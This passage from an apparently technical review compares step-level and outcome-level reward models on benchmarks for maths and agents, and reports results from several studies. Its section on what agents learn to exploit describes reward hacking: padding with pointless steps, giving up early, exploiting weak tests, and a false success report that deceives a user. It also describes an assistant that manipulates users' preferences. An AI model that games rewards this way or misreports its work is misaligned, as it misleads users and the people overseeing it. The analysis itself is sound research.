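The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives a bound that doesn't depend on length, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of an ORM's error has a fixed limit, however long the solution. An ORM may well make larger errors when it reads 200 agent steps than when it reads five. The proof also assumes that if the final step is correct, every earlier step was too, and it uses the product, while the experiments use the minimum.

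The measurements only partly support the argument. Both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs at judging correctness as solutions got longer. Across the 14 subjects, the generative PRM's gain over a majority vote tended to be smaller where solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.61), but the classifier PRM's gain had almost no correlation with length (−0.06). A PRM can also lose accuracy on longer solutions because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm.

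#### Recoveries and noisy labels

Some of the PRMs' losses come from the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The PRMs did particularly badly on these, and a larger base model made the PRMs worse but the ORMs better. To check that the ORMs hadn't memorized the answers, the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, so they had been using the steps.

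To test the effect of label noise, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The classifier PRM was very sensitive to this but the generative PRM was not, so label noise doesn't explain the generative PRM's weakness outside mathematics. They attribute that weakness to how they filtered its training data. They kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels, which happened less often for long solutions. This left 28% of the checks for the PRM, compared with 51% for the ORM, and the remaining solutions were unusually short.

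Efforts to fix this raised the PRMs' scores only slightly. A looser filter, which let 45.5% of the checks through, raised the generative PRM's score for choosing among 16 attempts by 0.6 points. Better labels from a Gemini model raised the classifier PRM from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the classifier ORM in the same test. Label quality may determine which classifier scores higher, but it doesn't explain the generative ORM's lead of several points.

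#### How far this applies to agents

All of these solutions are written answers to questions, and Lee and colleagues leave out tool use. Each step is a paragraph separated from the next by a blank line, and most solutions have fewer than ten steps. A reader can usually judge such an answer from the text. An agent's result is the state of its environment, and the agent's account of that state may be false, as in step 10 of the flight change. That account could mislead the generative ORM unless it also had access to the booking database.

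### Choosing among eight agent attempts

Fan and colleagues compared step and outcome judgments on agent runs in AgentProcessBench. Five language models, acting as evaluators, judged eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA web-research tasks. Each evaluator labelled every step and said whether the attempt had succeeded. The researchers then chose an attempt in four ways:

- the first attempt judged successful
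- the attempt with the most steps labelled right
- the attempt with the highest share of such steps
- two stages: keep the attempts judged successful, then rank them by their steps

| Evaluator | Outcome only | Two stages | Share of right steps | Number of right steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
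| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |

The figures are percentages of tasks solved. A majority vote reached 49.1%, and at least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4%.

With the best evaluator, adding step labels to the outcome judgment raised the success rate from 56.6% to 64.2%. When only one signal was used, both Qwen evaluators did better with step labels, while the DeepSeek and Gemini evaluators did better with outcome judgments. For the Qwen evaluator without thinking, adding the outcome judgment to the share of correct steps lowered the result.

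These differences are small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, where the best evaluator's 7.6-point gain would be four tasks. The outcome judgment was also at a disadvantage because it was only a yes or no. If an evaluator judged five attempts successful, the outcome rule took the first, while the two-stage rule could choose among them. An ORM that gives each attempt a probability could also have ranked them.

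The gain also depended on counting a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. When the evaluators judged each step independently instead, the best evaluator's two-stage result fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, below its outcome judgment alone. With independent judgments, an attempt that fails because of one early error can look almost perfect, whereas the rule lowers the share of correct steps in proportion to how much work depends on the error.

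### Scoring before the attempt is finished

Scoring unfinished attempts also lets the harness drop a bad branch before running the rest of it. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on software repairs. For each reported problem, a model writes a rubric that covers, for example, which files the repair should change and whether the agent avoids repeating useless tests. A second model scores the agent's work against the rubric.

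At each turn the agent proposes several actions. The scorer rates the trajectory so far with each action added, and in the fastest setting the harness executes only the best one. The table compares this with a single attempt and with several complete attempts run in parallel, for a 30-billion-parameter agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Executions per task |
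|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Parallel complete attempts | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Guided action by action | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The 1.3-point difference between guidance and parallel attempts is small enough to be due to chance. The saving is much clearer, since guidance reached about the same success rate but took 57% as long and used a third as many executions. A 4-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern, with success rates of 40.7% for guidance and 40.2% for parallel attempts. Guidance would probably be ahead if both methods had equal time, and Han and colleagues report that it was better at low and medium budgets.

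The experiment supports scoring trajectories early, whatever labels the scorer learned from, but it isn't evidence for step labels. The scorer learned from pairs of complete trajectories in which either one passed the tests and the other failed, or a judge using the rubric preferred one. It then scored unfinished trajectories without any training on labelled steps.

### What agents learn to exploit

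Using a score to choose among many attempts, or to train an agent, favours whatever the score overrates. Step scores and outcome scores overrate different things.

An agent can get good step scores by doing little. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the agents in AgentProcessBench but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks, before it could add more wrong steps. An agent trained to raise its share of correct steps could learn to give up early too.

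Each way of combining step scores can reward a different kind of bad behavior. In the earlier example, adding ten pointless lookups with scores of 0.98 would raise attempt B's mean from 0.86 to 0.94. Counting correct steps rewards padding even more directly, and in Fan and colleagues' test the count did worse than the share of correct steps with every evaluator. Padding never raises the minimum or the product, but both can reward an agent for stopping early or packing several actions into one turn. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) includes the maximum among its training rewards, on the idea that one decisive step may be enough. An agent could then earn a high reward with one good step, whatever it did in the others.

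DeepSeek's researchers gave up PRMs in training partly because of such reward hacking, but rewarding only the outcome can leave faulty reasoning uncorrected. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, a solver rewarded for right answers wrote that a man who changes masks twice on each of three daily outings "goes out 6 face masks every day", yet still got the right total for two days. Rewarding the solver with the ORM's score instead of the answer check reduced faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, presumably because the ORM had learned to check steps. Training lasted at most five rounds, so the result doesn't show that the ORM's score would stay reliable under much heavier optimization.

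For coding agents, Han and colleagues warn that incomplete tests may accept a repair that doesn't do what the user wanted. A pass-or-fail reward also treats a direct repair and a wasteful one alike. They therefore add the rubric score s, between 0 and 1, to the test result:

reward = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail

reward = γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass

Here γ is between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.7, failed attempts earn between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1, so an agent can't make up for a failed test by following the rubric. Compared with training on test results alone, this reward raised the larger agent's success rate from 61.1% to 63.5% and reduced the text it generated by about a tenth. But the formula doesn't protect against weak tests, since a repair that exploits a gap in them still earns more than any honest attempt that fails.

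Step feedback can also remove an incentive to manipulate the person giving it. Uesato and colleagues describe how an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing from the later change in their preferences. In the flight change, an assistant scored by a satisfaction survey right after the conversation would be rewarded for the false report in step 10, while a reviewer who knew about the failed bookings would mark the report as wrong.

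This protection applies only to step scores that judge the action itself. Scores based on rollouts or on the progress advantage are estimates of how much an action raises the final reward. If the final reward comes from that survey, those scores will favour the false report too.

### Ranking attempts and choosing a return point

Ranking trajectories well doesn't show that a PRM can locate errors. Suppose one PRM gives step 5 of the flight change a score of 0.05, and another gives high scores to steps 5 and 6 but 0.05 to step 7. Under the minimum rule, both give the trajectory the same score and rank it equally low. Only the first PRM would send the harness back to a point where the customer still has a ticket.

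A verifier can also lose points in a ranking test because it found a real error. When Lee and colleagues' PRMs reject a solution that contains a wrong step but reaches the right answer, the rejection counts as a mistake. It is a mistake when the goal is to choose an answer, but it may be correct when the goal is to find the first error in the reasoning.

An ORM's single score doesn't show where a trajectory went wrong, but a harness could run the ORM on every prefix and look for a drop in the score. Uesato and colleagues did something similar when they compared an ORM's predictions with step labels. An ORM used this way is scoring steps, so it would need the same tests of localization accuracy as a PRM. The 85% agreement in grade-school mathematics doesn't measure how well the ORM locates the first mistake, because it pools all steps, including those after that mistake.

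A retry system could adapt Fan and colleagues' two-stage rule by using the outcome judgment to decide whether an attempt needs repair, then the step labels to decide where to resume it. They tested the rule only for choosing among finished attempts.
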